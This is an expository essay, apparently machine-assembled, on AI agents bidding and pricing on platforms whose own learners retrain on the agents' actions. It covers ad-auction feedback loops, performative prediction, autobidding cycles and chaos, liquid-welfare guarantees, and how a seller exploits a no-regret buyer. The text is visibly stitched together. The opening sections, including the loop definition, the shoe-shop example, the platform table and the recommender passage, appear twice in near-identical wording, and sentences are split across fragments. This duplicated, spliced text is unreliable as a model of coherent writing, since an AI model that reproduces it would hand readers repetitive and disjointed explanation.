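# AI agents acting on platforms run by other opaque learning systems

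## The basic loop between an agent and a learning platform

Here, an AI agent is software that chooses actions such as bids, prices, posts or orders to pursue a goal its owner has set. Many agents work on platforms that other companies run, such as advertising networks, online shops, video feeds and exchanges. These platforms use their own algorithms to decide who gets an ad or which product comes first. A platform learner is an algorithm of this kind that updates itself on incoming data, including data from the agent's actions. The platform is opaque to the agent because the agent cannot see the learner's rules, objective or current state and has to infer them from outcomes. The two systems are coupled when the output of each becomes part of the other's input.

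Advertising on Facebook is one example. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) explains that Facebook ranks competing ads by "total value" rather than by bid alone. Total value combines the bid, an estimate of how likely people are to act on the ad, and the ad's quality and relevance to the user. The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram* describes the same three factors in an auction that Meta runs billions of times a day.

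Suppose an agent manages an ad for a shoe shop. Of the people who see the ad, 2% of women and 1% of men click on it, and women cost more to reach because other advertisers want them too. At a low bid, the agent loses most of the auctions for women, so its audience is 80% men and its click rate is 1.2%. When the agent raises its bid, it wins more of those auctions, half the audience is women, and the click rate rises to 1.5%. The delivery model learns from the new clicks and shows the ad to more people who resemble those who clicked. The audience becomes 60% women and the click rate rises to 1.6%. The agent sees only a report that the click rate rose by a third after it raised its bid. If it concludes that the ad has become more attractive, it will base its next bid on a mistake, because the click rate rose only because the audience changed.

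The numbers are invented, but the first step is well supported. Ali and colleagues ran identical ads at the same target audience and changed only the daily budget, from $1 to $50, leaving Facebook to bid on their behalf. The share of men among the people reached fell from over 55% at very low budgets to under 45% at high ones. Competition for users is enough to explain that shift, without any learning. Their evidence about the platform's predictions comes from another experiment, in which they made images more than 98% transparent. People saw a blank white square, but delivery still differed according to the hidden image. Facebook's software had apparently classified the picture and picked an audience before viewers' reactions could affect delivery.

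The best evidence that platforms update on clicks is what they tell advertisers. Jon Loomer, who writes about Facebook advertising, quotes the company's definition of a "learning phase", in which the delivery system explores again after a significant edit, results are less stable and the cost per action is usually worse. Google's *About bid strategy learning in Search Ads 360* warns of similar fluctuations after a change of target or settings. So an agent that edits a campaign and judges the edit by the next day's figures is partly measuring the platform's relearning. Whether the resulting error fades or grows depends on the loop gain, the factor by which one trip around the loop multiplies a small error.

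### Four kinds of platform

The same loop appears in other places, with different controls and different blind spots.

| Platform | What the agent controls | What the platform side learns from | What the agent can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad auction | Bid or target, budget, timing, text and image | Who clicks or buys after being shown the ad | Its own impressions, clicks and spending; little about auctions it lost |
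| Recommender system | Content, titles, descriptions of itself | What people open, watch or cite, across all publishers | Reach and response for its own items |
| Online pricing | Its own prices and promotions | Visits and sales at each price, across all sellers | Its own sales and, often, rivals' posted prices |
| Trading venue | Size, timing and limit price of orders | Order flow, which market makers use to adjust quotes | Public prices, news, its own completed trades |

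An advertiser's software can control many settings but gets much less information back. Facebook's *Bidding*, a guide for developers, lists bid strategies, optimization goals, budgets, pacing and, for some users, bid multipliers. *Media Trading with Censored Auction Prices* (2026) treats the market price as hidden, with the auction's outcome determining whether the bidder learns it. A bidder that loses may learn only that the price was above its bid. A cautious agent therefore learns little about expensive auctions, and what it knows about the market depends on how it bids. That knowledge also goes out of date. Rivals' strategies and the supply of ad slots drift continuously, according to *Auto-Bidding with Disentangled Advertiser Profiles and Train-Free Adaptation* (2026), so any fixed bidding setting soon stops being the best one, and the agent has to readjust based on its remaining budget,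 the remaining time and its past bids.

In a recommender system, the platform can have much more information than the agents acting on it. In the simulation behind *Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems* (2026), websites publish profiles, a user's agent picks sites from those profiles before receiving any documents, and content agents rewrite their profiles after each round. The platform keeps service records for the whole market, while each website has only the history of requests it received. I expect a similar imbalance on most commercial platforms because the operator handles everybody's traffic.

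## The basic loop between an agent and a learning platform

An AI agent is software that chooses actions, such as bids, prices, posts or orders, to pursue a goal its owner has set. Many agents work on platforms that other companies run, such as advertising networks, online shops, video feeds and exchanges. These platforms use their own algorithms to decide who gets an ad or which product comes first. A platform learner is an algorithm of this kind that updates itself on incoming data, including the data the agent's actions produce. The platform is opaque to the agent because the agent cannot read the learner's rules, objective or current state and has to infer them from outcomes. The agent and the learner are coupled when each one's output becomes part of the other's input.

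Facebook, for example, ranks competing ads by "total value", which combines the bid, an estimate of how likely people are to act on the ad, and the ad's quality and relevance to the user (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019, *Discrimination through optimization*). The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram* describes the same three ingredients in an auction that Meta runs billions of times a day. Google's display auction considers campaign goals and a quality score as well as the bid, according to Google's *About the Display Network ad auction*.

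Suppose an agent manages an ad for a shoe shop. Of the people who see the ad, 2% of women and 1% of men click on it. Women cost more to reach because other advertisers want them too. At a low bid, the agent loses most of the auctions for women, so its audience is 80% men and its click rate is 1.2%. When the agent raises its bid, it wins more of the expensive auctions. Half the audience is now women, and the click rate rises to 1.5%. The delivery model uses the new clicks to direct the ad towards people who resemble those who clicked, which makes the audience 60% women and raises the click rate to 1.6%. The agent sees only that the click rate rose by a third after it raised its bid. If it concludes that the ad has become more attractive, when only the audience has changed, it will base its next bid on that mistake.

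These numbers are only illustrative, but there is good evidence for the first step. Ali and colleagues ran identical ads at the same target audience and changed only the daily budget, from $1 to $50, leaving Facebook to bid on their behalf. The share of men among the people reached fell from over 55% at very low budgets to under 45% at high ones. Competition for users can explain that shift without any learning. In another experiment, relevant to the platform's predictions, they made images more than 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square. Delivery still differed according to the hidden image. Facebook's software had apparently classified the image and picked an audience before viewers' reactions could affect delivery.

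The best evidence here that platforms update on clicks is what they tell advertisers. Jon Loomer, who writes about Facebook advertising, quotes the company's definition of a "learning phase", in which the delivery system explores again after a significant edit, results are less stable and the cost per action is usually worse. Google's *About bid strategy learning in Search Ads 360* warns of similar fluctuations after a change of target or settings. So an agent that edits a campaign and judges the edit by the next day's figures is partly measuring the platform's relearning. Whether the resulting error fades or grows depends on the loop gain, the factor by which one trip around the loop multiplies a small error.

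### Four kinds of platform

The same loop can arise on other platforms, with different controls and different blind spots.

| Platform | What the agent controls | What the platform side learns from | What the agent can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad auction | Bid or target, budget, timing, text and image | Who clicks or buys after seeing the ad | Its own impressions, clicks and spending; little about auctions it lost |
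| Recommender system | Content, titles, descriptions of itself | What people open, watch or cite, across all publishers | Reach and response for its own items |
| Online pricing | Its own prices and promotions | Visits and sales at each price, across all sellers | Its own sales and, often, rivals' posted prices |
| Trading venue | Size, timing and limit price of orders | Order flow, which market makers use to adjust quotes | Public prices, news, its own completed trades |

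An advertiser's software can control many settings on an ad platform but gets much less information back. Facebook's *Bidding*, a guide for developers, lists bid strategies, optimization goals, budgets, pacing and, for some users, bid multipliers. *Media Trading with Censored Auction Prices* (2026) treats the market price as hidden, and how much the bidder learns about it depends on the outcome of each auction. A bidder that loses may find out only that the price was above its bid. An agent that bids cautiously therefore learns little about expensive auctions, and what it knows about the market depends on its own bidding policy. Rivals' strategies and the supply of ad slots also drift continuously, according to *Auto-Bidding with Disentangled Advertiser Profiles and Train-Free Adaptation* (2026), so any fixed setting soon stops being the best one, and the agent has to readjust using its remaining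 budget, the remaining time and its past bids.

A recommender platform can have much more information than the agents acting on it. *Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems* (2026) simulates a market in which websites publish profiles, a user's agent picks sites from those profiles before any documents are returned, and content agents rewrite their profiles after each round. The platform keeps service records for the whole market, while each website has only the history of its own requests. Most commercial platforms probably have the same asymmetry, since the operator handles everyone's traffic.

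Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026) point out in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* that when an AI shopping assistant builds a shortlist from posted prices, a seller's price affects both whether the product makes the list and how much it sells there. A pricing agent that loses sales after raising a price may be unable to tell whether shoppers rejected the product or never saw it.

On an exchange, the rule that matches buyers with sellers is usually public and fixed, and the traders and market makers do the learning. In the testbed from *Macro Control and Capability Evaluation of Black-Box World Models* (2026), for instance, ten language-model agents trade one index through an order book, the running list of offers to buy and sell. Such agents may not gain much from what they can observe. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) gave language-model traders public prices and published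 headlines, and found that they earned as much without the headlines.

### Who is learning: the platform or the other agents

A platform that learns, like the one the shoe shop's agent faces, is easy to confuse with a platform whose rules stay fixed while several agents on it learn about one another. If all the other agents left, the remaining agent would face a stable problem under fixed rules and could solve it by patient trial and error, but a learning platform would keep changing in response to it.

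Far more research covers platforms with fixed rules than platforms that learn. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) have sellers' algorithms set prices repeatedly in a market where the cheapest seller always gets the customers. In *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026) study bidding programs that keep adjusting, and prove that the system can behave chaotically even when the auction rule never changes. The benchmark *PlatformBid* (2026) replaces a lone bidder with many that respond to one another, and adds a floor price to prevent them from colluding on low bids. In *AI and collusion* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed the evidence on algorithmic collusion, and the theory, simulations and field studies it cited in support of the concern were about sellers' pricing.

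The platform's learning gets much less attention. *Model Monotonicity in Autobidding Auctions* (Badanidiyuru, 2026) notes that earlier theory takes the platform's prediction model as given, and so leaves out what happens when the model improves. A more accurate model changes who wins each auction, the bidding software adapts to the new predictions, and the platform's revenue can rise or fall. But the paper compares a coarse model with a finer one, both perfectly calibrated. Neither trains on data that the bidders generate, so the analysis still omits part of the loop. Limited access to platforms is probably a large part of why their learning gets less study. Anyone can simulate two sellers, but Ali and colleagues attribute the shortage of work on ad delivery to the difficulty of studying it without the platforms' internal data.

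In some studies, only one party is an AI. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) tests AI buyers against sellers represented only by estimated payoff tables, so it provides no evidence on learning or collusion among sellers, a limitation stated in the paper.

### Prices, auctions and learning rules

A small example of price competition introduces most of the vocabulary. Two shops sell similar goods that cost them nothing to make. A shop that charges *p* while its rival charges *r* sells 12 − 2*p* + *r* units. If both charge $4, each sells 8 units and earns $32, and neither can gain by changing its own price alone. That makes $4 the Nash price, the competitive benchmark for a single round. If both charge $6, each sells 6 units and earns $36. This is the highest combined total they can earn, so $6 is the monopoly price. But either shop can then earn more by undercutting the other. A shop that drops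 to $4.50 while its rival stays at $6 earns $40.50 and leaves the rival with $27.

The price index runs from 0 at the Nash price to 1 at the monopoly price, so if both shops charge $5, the index is 0.5. Bichler and colleagues instead set 0 at marginal cost and 1 at the highest permitted price. In their market this gives nearly the same scale, because competition between sellers of identical goods pushes the Nash price almost to cost. Any price above the Nash price, $4 here, is supracompetitive, whatever caused it. Algorithmic collusion occurs when learning algorithms produce supracompetitive outcomes without being designed to. Some authors also require enforcement, meaning that rivals respond to undercutting in a way that makes it unprofitable.

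Ad auctions mostly follow one of two payment rules. With bids of $5, $3 and $2, the $5 bidder wins under both, but pays $5 in a first-price auction and $3 in a second-price auction. Most advertisers give an autobidder a budget or a target, such as a minimum return on spending or an average cost per sale, and the software bids across many auctions to meet it. In Badanidiyuru's model, the bid is a multiplier times the target cost times the platform's predicted chance of a sale. With a multiplier of 1, a target of $20 and a predicted chance of 2%, the autobidder bids 40 cents. If the platform's model revises the chance to 3%, the bid rises to 60 cents, so a change in the platform's prediction changes the bid even when the advertiser has done nothing.

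Q-learning, the trial-and-error method in many pricing simulations, keeps a running estimate of the long-term value of each action in each situation. Suppose one of the two shops values each later round at 90% of the one before. Holding the price at $6 forever is then worth $360, and a permanent return to $4 is worth $320. Suppose also that the shop's stored value for undercutting is $360. It tries $4.50, earns $40.50, and sets off a price war worth $320 from the next round on. Undercutting was therefore worth 40.50 + 0.9 × 320 = $328.50. If the algorithm moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new figure, the stored value falls to $356.85, and holding at $6 now looks better. The algorithm can learn this without a built-in rule about retaliation, but only if the rival does retaliate and the algorithm tries each option often enough for its estimates to be reliable.

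Regret is a different standard for judging an algorithm. It is how much more the algorithm would have earned by always taking the single action that was best in hindsight. If both shops charge $6 for ten rounds, each earns $360. A shop that had charged $4.50 throughout against the same rival prices would have earned $405, so the regret is $45. But a rival that learns would hardly have stayed at $6 for ten rounds. A stricter measure, calibrated or swap regret, is how much more an algorithm would have earned by replacing each action it used with a better one every time it used that action.

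Researchers often test an algorithm in self-play, against copies of itself, but the results may not hold against other opponents. Bichler and colleagues found that two copies of UCB, a method that favours options with high average returns or few trials, ended near the price ceiling, with an index of 0.93. Against PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, UCB ended at 0.25.

### How much people delegate by late 2026

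Delegation has gone furthest in advertising, where Anagnostides and colleagues say autobidding is increasingly dominant. Jon Loomer writes that Meta usually sets the bids on its platforms, by default seeking the most results the budget allows. The bidding agent then belongs to the platform, and an advertiser's own agent works one level up, on goals, budgets and content. *AdCoEvo* (2026) is a research system for that level. It divides an advertising account among several agents, diagnoses results at the end of each period and updates the agents' policies once the feedback has settled.

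Merchants have been more careful about letting language models set prices. Bichler and colleagues report that vendors now supply designs for agents that connect to a shop's catalogue, stock and pricing systems and can prepare price changes for a person to approve. The CMA notes that older pricing algorithms have run for decades in airlines, hotels and retail, but it wrote in March 2026 that "the current reality may be modest" for agentic AI.

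Orders placed by shopping agents are growing very fast from almost nothing. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), using data from the company's merchant network, counted 197 times as many agent-placed orders in the week of Black Friday and Cyber Monday as in the 2025 peak season. Yet *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) puts the agents' share at about one order in 6,150. Most people still use AI to choose and then buy for themselves. The 91% rise in AI traffic to US shops in Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reflects this behaviour, since it counts people clicking on links. Shoppers' lack of trust and agents' limited competence both hold delegation back. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 23% of adults trust generative AI to handle transactions for them. It also reports that when Visa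 sent 22 agents shopping for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion.

Even at this scale, the agents' behaviour can enter the platforms' training data. Forter found that 80% of agent orders in late November went through shops' ordinary web pages, where the agent browses, fills the cart and pays much as a person would. However, Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026) reports that agents are less susceptible to ads made for humans. If a shop's ranking or advertising model cannot tell agents from people, it will learn from the behaviour of both.

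## Mathematical results on whether coupled learners settle down

The loop gain depends on how strongly an agent corrects its errors and how strongly the platform responds. Suppose an agent wants an ad to bring in 20 sales a day. It bids *x*, and the platform delivers *kx* sales, where *k* is the strength of the platform's response. Each day the agent raises its bid by *a* times any shortfall, or lowers it by *a* times any excess. After a shortfall of *e*, the bid rises by *ae* and sales rise by *ake*, which leaves a shortfall of (1 − *ak*)*e*. The loop gain is 1 − *ak*. Errors die out only if it is between −1 and 1, so *ak* must be between 0 and 2.

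The table follows an agent with *a* = 0.5 that starts 8 sales short. A negative shortfall means too many sales.

| Platform's response, *k* | Loop gain, 1 − *ak* | Shortfall on successive days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 8, −4, 2, −1 |
| 5 | −1.5 | 8, −12, 18, −27 |

A developer who tests this agent at *k* = 1 sees its error halve each day. If a platform update then raises *k* to 5, the error grows each day, even though the agent's code is unchanged. Only the agent is learning here, and the platform's response stays fixed between updates. But the agent cannot look up *k*, so it may not detect that *k* has passed the limit until its sales begin to swing.

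Delay makes the limit stricter. Many sales happen days after the click, so the agent may have to base today's correction on an old shortfall. If its information is one round late, the next shortfall is the current one minus *ak* times the one before, and errors die out only if *ak* is below 1. At *k* = 3, where the agent settled without delay, the shortfalls now run 8, 8, −4, −16, −10, 14, 29, because the agent keeps correcting errors that its earlier corrections have already removed. Smaller corrections would help, but they work slowly. With *a* = 0.1, errors would die out at *k* = 5 even with the delay, but at *k* = 1 an error would take about six days to halve.

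### Platforms that retrain on data they have changed

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies the opposite arrangement, in which a model learns and the people or agents it affects respond by a fixed rule. In the paper's example, a bank predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The model that delivers the shoe shop's ad is in a similar position, because it chooses the audience whose clicks it learns from.

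Write *θ* for the model's parameters and *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of data that results from using it. Each retraining picks the parameters with the lowest average loss, a measure of prediction error, on the data that the previous model produced. The process has reached a stable point when retraining returns the model already in use. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if *ε* < *γ*/*β*, where:

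- *ε* is the sensitivity of the data. If the parameters move by a distance *d*, the data distribution moves by at most *εd*. The measure of movement is the earth mover's distance, roughly how far the average data point has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
- *β* limits how quickly the gradient of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change.
- *γ* is the minimum curvature of the loss. A high *γ* gives the loss a sharp minimum, which shifts little when the data change.

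Retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most *εβ*/*γ*, so the size of the loop gain is at most this ratio. If the ratio is 0.5, each retraining at least halves the distance to the stable point. This assumes unlimited data. With finite samples, the proof requires *ε* to be less than half of *γ*/*β*, and it guarantees only that the model ends up close to the stable point.

If the data are too sensitive to the model's predictions, retraining may never settle down. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts ½ or more, and 1 whenever it predicts less. Retraining produces the predictions 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, each as wrong as it could be, while a constant prediction of ½ would have a quarter of the loss. An ad platform could fall into a similar cycle if it showed an ad to everyone when it expected many clicks, and only to the keenest users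 when it expected few.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that retraining can converge to the worst model available. Suppose the loss is ½*θ*² − *zθ*, and using the model makes the data point *z* equal to 0.7*θ*. Retraining then multiplies *θ* by 0.7 each time and converges to 0. The loss in actual use is ½*θ*² − 0.7*θ*² = −0.2*θ*², which is highest at *θ* = 0. Each retraining therefore raises the platform's loss in use, even though each new model is the best fit to the latest data.

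Small enough corrections always restored stability in the sales example, but they may not help a platform that retrains. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) shows that once *ε* reaches *γ*/*β*, a model that learns by gradient steps can fail to converge whatever the step size. Above that threshold, each update can shift the data so far that the next gradient points further in the same direction.

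It is hard to say whether any real platform meets the conditions for convergence. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the guarantee no longer holds if any of the three assumptions fails, and the loss of a large neural network generally has no minimum curvature. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a stable point may not exist, using a retraining rule that has no fixed point. For a platform that faces AI agents, the bigger problem is that the theory treats *D*(*θ*) as fixed, so the same model always produces the same data. An agent that learns breaks this assumption, because its response to a model depends on its past experience.

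### How an autobidder adjusts its bids

Autobidding theory covers many learners at once, but they learn about one another while the auction and its predictions stay fixed. *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an advertiser who wants as many purchases as possible at an average of no more than $2 each. The $2 limit is a return-on-spend constraint, which requires the total value of the clicks the advertiser wins, at $2 per expected purchase, to be at least what the advertiser pays for them. The slack, *U*, is that value minus the payment.

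The autobidder multiplies each item's value by a multiplier *m* to set its bid. In a second-price auction, a bidder with a multiplier of 1 never pays more than an item is worth, so it usually pays less in total than the value it wins. It can spend this slack on items that cost more than their value. In an example from the paper, a bidder with a multiplier of 1 wins two items worth 8 in total and pays 7, which leaves a slack of 1. If it raises its multiplier to 7/6, it also wins an item worth 7 at a price of 8, which uses up the slack.

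The autobidder raises its multiplier when it has slack and lowers it when it overspends. In continuous time the rule is d*m*/d*t* = *U*, where *U* is the slack, which depends on every bidder's multiplier. The average slack over a period is therefore the total change in the multiplier divided by the length of the period. If the multiplier stays within bounds, this average approaches zero as the period gets longer. The advertiser then meets its target in the long run even if its bids never settle, and it may not notice the swings if it checks only long-run averages.

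### Cycles and multiple stable states

Paes Leme and colleagues prove that two autobidders following this rule always settle if each item contributes only a tiny part of the total value and the multipliers start above 1 and stay bounded. But the bidders can settle in very different places, and a tiny difference between their starting multipliers can decide which one loses out. Suppose two bidders compete for two items, and each values its favourite at 2 and the other's favourite at 1. If both multipliers are 2, each bidder wins its favourite at a price of 2. The slightest difference between the multipliers then grows until one is at least 2 and the other is 1. The bidder with the high multiplier wins both items for 3, exactly what they are worth to it, and the other wins nothing. Neither has any slack, so neither changes its bids, and the total value has fallen from 4 to 3.

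Three bidders can keep adjusting their bids in a cycle forever. In the paper's example, each bidder wins the item it values at 2, and a rival who values that item at 1 sets the price. If bidder 1 raises its bid multiplier, bidder 2 pays more and lowers its own. Bidder 3 then pays less and raises its multiplier, which increases the price for bidder 1. Bidder 1 responds by lowering its multiplier, and the same adjustments follow in the opposite direction. In simulations from three random starting points, the bids all ended up in the same cycle.

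In a ring like this, the outcome depends on whether the number of bidders is odd or even. With an odd number, a rise in one bidder's multiplier travels around the ring and raises that bidder's own price, which pushes the multiplier back down. The simulated rings of three and five bidders both cycled. With an even number, the rise lowers the bidder's own price instead, which pushes the multiplier up further. The simulated ring of four had two stable states, in which high and low multipliers alternated around the ring. Linking three rings of three produced quasi-periodic bids, which never exactly repeat because they combine two rhythms that never line up.

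There is probably no fast method that can tell, for every market, whether it can settle. Paes Leme and colleagues prove that they can turn any network of logical conditions into a market whose stable states correspond one to one with the network's solutions, and deciding whether such a network has a solution is NP-hard.

Convergence also depends on the auction format. Under a first-price rule, the multipliers converge to 1 in any market, because the winner pays its own bid and a multiplier above 1 means overspending. In one simulated market, the researchers charged winners a blend of the first and second price, and the bids stopped converging once the weight on the second price rose above about 85%. However, scaling every bid by the same multiplier is not always the best strategy in a first-price auction, so bidders may have reason to use a different rule that does not converge.

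### Chaos in autobidding

Cycles are predictable, but Anagnostides and colleagues found that the same update rule can produce chaos, in which bids stay within bounds but tiny differences between starting points grow exponentially. They showed this mainly by designing a market that imitates Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit that mathematicians have studied as an example of chaos since the 1980s.

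Each of the circuit's three changing quantities corresponds to one bidder's multiplier, rescaled to stay between 1.1 and 1.9. Each bidder's slack must then depend on the multipliers in the same way as the circuit's rates of change depend on its quantities. The researchers reproduce the part of this dependence that comes from a bidder's own multiplier by using many small items with carefully chosen reserve prices, the lowest prices the auction will accept. As the multiplier rises, the bidder wins more of these items at a loss, and the number of items at each price determines how fast its slack falls.

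The links between bidders are harder to reproduce. A rival that raises its multiplier generally pushes up prices and reduces a bidder's slack, but the circuit also needs links in which an increase in one quantity speeds up another. The researchers therefore add a mirror bidder for each original bidder and design the market so that the mirror's multiplier stays close to 3 minus the original's. When the original raises its multiplier, the mirror lowers its own. This reduces the price for whichever bidder competes with the mirror and gives that bidder more slack.

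The market's copy of the circuit becomes more accurate as the mirrors react faster, and the researchers prove that it can match the circuit's equations as closely as they like. Their evidence that the copy is itself chaotic is numerical. In one simulation, the gap between two runs with nearly identical starting points grew about tenfold every 16 units of time. The researchers also checked a geometric condition from an earlier computer-assisted proof about the circuit, but did not repeat the check with interval arithmetic, which would have strictly bounded the rounding errors.

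This form of chaos does not depend on the bidders' step size, because time is continuous. When bidders update in separate rounds and take large steps, chaos can occur in a much simpler market. If the two bidders in the earlier two-item example start with the same multiplier *m*, each wins its favourite item and pays *m* for it, which leaves slack of 2 − *m*. In each round, the update rule multiplies *m* by exp(*η*(2 − *m*)), where *η* is the learning rate. Near the resting point of *m* = 2, each round multiplies a small error by 1 − 2*η*. This is the loop gain 1 − *ak* again, with *a* = *η* and *k* = 2.

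At a learning rate of 0.9, the factor is −0.8 and the bids settle. At 1.1, it is −1.2 and the multiplier alternates between values near 1 and 3. At 1.5, the simulated bids follow no repeating pattern, and the proof of chaos applies from about 1.61 upwards. In continuous time, the same two bidders with equal multipliers would settle at 2.

This chaos also disappears if the rule forbids multipliers below 1, a sensible restriction because a bidder in a second-price auction has nothing to gain from them. The market then falls into a simple two-step cycle, even at high learning rates. The restriction doesn't affect the imitation of Chua's circuit, whose multipliers never go below 1.

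Even when a single bidder faces fixed reserve prices and nobody else in the market is learning, its behavior can be chaotic if its steps are large enough. If the items are spread evenly over the reserve prices and the bidder adds *η* times its slack to its multiplier each round, the multiplier follows the logistic map, a textbook example of chaos. Average value and revenue in this market were both far below 2, their level when the bids settle. In the chaotic market with two bidders, both averages stayed at 4, the same as in the settled state.

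### A guarantee that does not need convergence

Two papers prove a limit on how much value a market can lose when bids do not settle. *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions* (Gaitonde, Li and colleagues, 2022) covers bidders with budgets, and *Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (Lucier, Pattathil and colleagues, 2023) adds return-on-spend targets. Both measure liquid welfare, the most advertisers would be willing to pay for what they win. An advertiser with a budget of $100 who wins clicks worth $150 adds $100 to the total.

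If every bidder uses this algorithm, expected liquid welfare is at least half that of the best possible allocation, minus an error that becomes negligible per auction as the number of auctions grows. This guarantee holds even if the bids never converge, which matters because finding an equilibrium of these bidding games is PPAD-hard. There is probably no method that is fast in all cases, so designers cannot count on their autobidders to find an equilibrium.

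The algorithm that Lucier and colleagues propose starts with a bid low enough to meet the return target in every auction, and raises it only as slack in that target builds up. It computes a second bid from the budget and places the lower of the two. The proof considers each advertiser in each auction. If an advertiser bids at least what the item is worth under its return target and still loses, the winner pays at least that much, so the auction's revenue covers the lost value. If the advertiser bids less than that, its budget must be limiting its bid. Over any run of such auctions it spends close to its planned rate, so it already gets about as much value as its budget would let it contribute to the best allocation.

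The best possible welfare is therefore at most the actual welfare plus the revenue, apart from the small error. Advertisers never pay more than their liquid welfare, so revenue cannot exceed welfare, and the best possible welfare is at most twice the actual welfare. An equilibrium can come very close to this limit. If the two bidders from the earlier market valued their favourite items at 100 instead of 2, the state in which one of them wins both items would have a welfare of 101, compared with a best possible welfare of 200.

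The guarantee assumes that values come from the same distribution in every round, so it does not cover a platform whose predictions change as it learns. It also requires small steps, which excludes the chaotic bidders with high learning rates. Advertisers cannot rely on every low-regret algorithm for the same protection. Gaitonde and colleagues show that when bidders have budgets, low regret alone does not guarantee any particular share of the best possible welfare.

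Half the potential value is also a low standard, since a market could lose 40% of that value and still meet it. The guarantee applies only to the total, so one advertiser may do very badly, and a strategic rival may still be able to exploit a predictable algorithm.

### From constructed markets to real auctions

The results on cycles and chaos show what can happen, but not how often. The researchers chose the values, items and reserve prices to produce the behaviour. The imitation of Chua's circuit requires mirror bidders and precisely placed reserve prices, and the ring of three requires each bidder to face price pressure mainly from one rival. An advertiser in a large auction faces many rivals, whose swings in bidding may cancel out. They are less likely to cancel out if most advertisers use the platform's own autobidder, since copies of the same software may react to a shock in the same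 way.

Paes Leme and colleagues also assume that autobidders predict values and prices perfectly, and that only the bids change over time. In real auctions, predictions contain errors, and demand, budgets and rivals change from day to day. These errors and changes could disrupt a cycle or hide it, and a campaign may end before a slow cycle is complete. Live markets can be unstable, as the 2010 Flash Crash in US shares showed, but erratic bids alone are not evidence of chaos, because changing demand could also produce them.

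Simulations based on real auctions are more informative about ordinary conditions. Gaitonde and colleagues took about 2.4 million auctions from Microsoft's Bing over seven days in April 2022, and substituted their algorithm's bids for those of every campaign that took part in at least 1,000 of them. In second-price auctions, regret grew roughly as the number of auctions to the power of 0.57. With 100 times as many auctions, an advertiser's total regret would be about 14 times as large, and its regret per auction about 86% lower. The result for first-price auctions was slightly better.

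These simulations measured regret and welfare but did not test whether the bids settled. Lucier and colleagues tracked the multipliers in synthetic markets and found that some had not settled by the end of the simulation. Their algorithm still met its constraints and achieved high welfare. In both studies, the bidders learned while the process that generated click rates stayed fixed. If the platform also retrained its click model on these auctions, neither the welfare guarantee nor the convergence condition from Perdomo and colleagues would apply.

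## Mathematical results on which learner gains at the other's expense

An agent can have almost no regret and still lose most of its profit to a platform that knows how it learns. Regret is the gap between what the agent earned and what the best single action would have earned, and the platform can choose prices at which no single action does well. The agent's regret then stays close to zero even if it overpays for long stretches.

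### Selling to a buyer that learns

*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) calculates how much a seller can earn this way. Only the buyer learns, and the seller sets its whole schedule in advance, knowing only the type of algorithm the buyer uses.

The strategy works against mean-based algorithms, which rarely choose an action whose total payoff so far is well below another's. If an action's total trails another's by more than *γT* after some of the *T* rounds, the algorithm picks it with probability at most *γ*, where *γ* shrinks towards zero as *T* grows. Many standard methods are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, which makes an action exponentially more likely as its total payoff grows. Common versions of EXP3, a similar method for agents that see only the payoff of the action they took, are also mean-based.

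In the paper's example, the item is worth 1/4 to the buyer in half of the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter of them and 1 in the remaining quarter, in random order. The best fixed price earns the seller 1/4 per round on average, or 300 over 1,200 rounds. The seller instead lets the buyer bid 0 or 1. A bid of 0 costs nothing and gets nothing. A bid of 1 always gets the item, which is free for the first 600 rounds and costs 1 in each of the last 600. For each value, the buyer separately tracks the total gain from bidding 1 and keeps bidding 1 until that total falls to zero.

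| Value of the item | Rounds with this value | Gain from bidding 1 by round 600 | Gain per purchase after that | Buyer stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 600 | 75 | −3/4 | Round 800 |
| 1/2 | 300 | 75 | −1/2 | Round 1,200 |
| 1 | 300 | 150 | 0 | Never |

From round 601 to round 800, the buyer pays 1 in every round, which earns the seller 200. After that, the buyer buys in only half the rounds, which earns the seller another 200. The total is 400 instead of 300.

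The buyer ends with no regret. When the item is worth 1/2, the buyer gains 75 in the first half and loses 75 in the second, for a total of zero, which it would also have earned by always bidding 0 or always bidding 1. It could have kept the 75 by stopping at round 600, but regret is measured only against strategies that stay the same throughout.

The seller can get as close as it likes to 600, the total value of the items to the buyer, by offering more bids, with free and expensive periods that start at different times. The same schedule works for any distribution of values.

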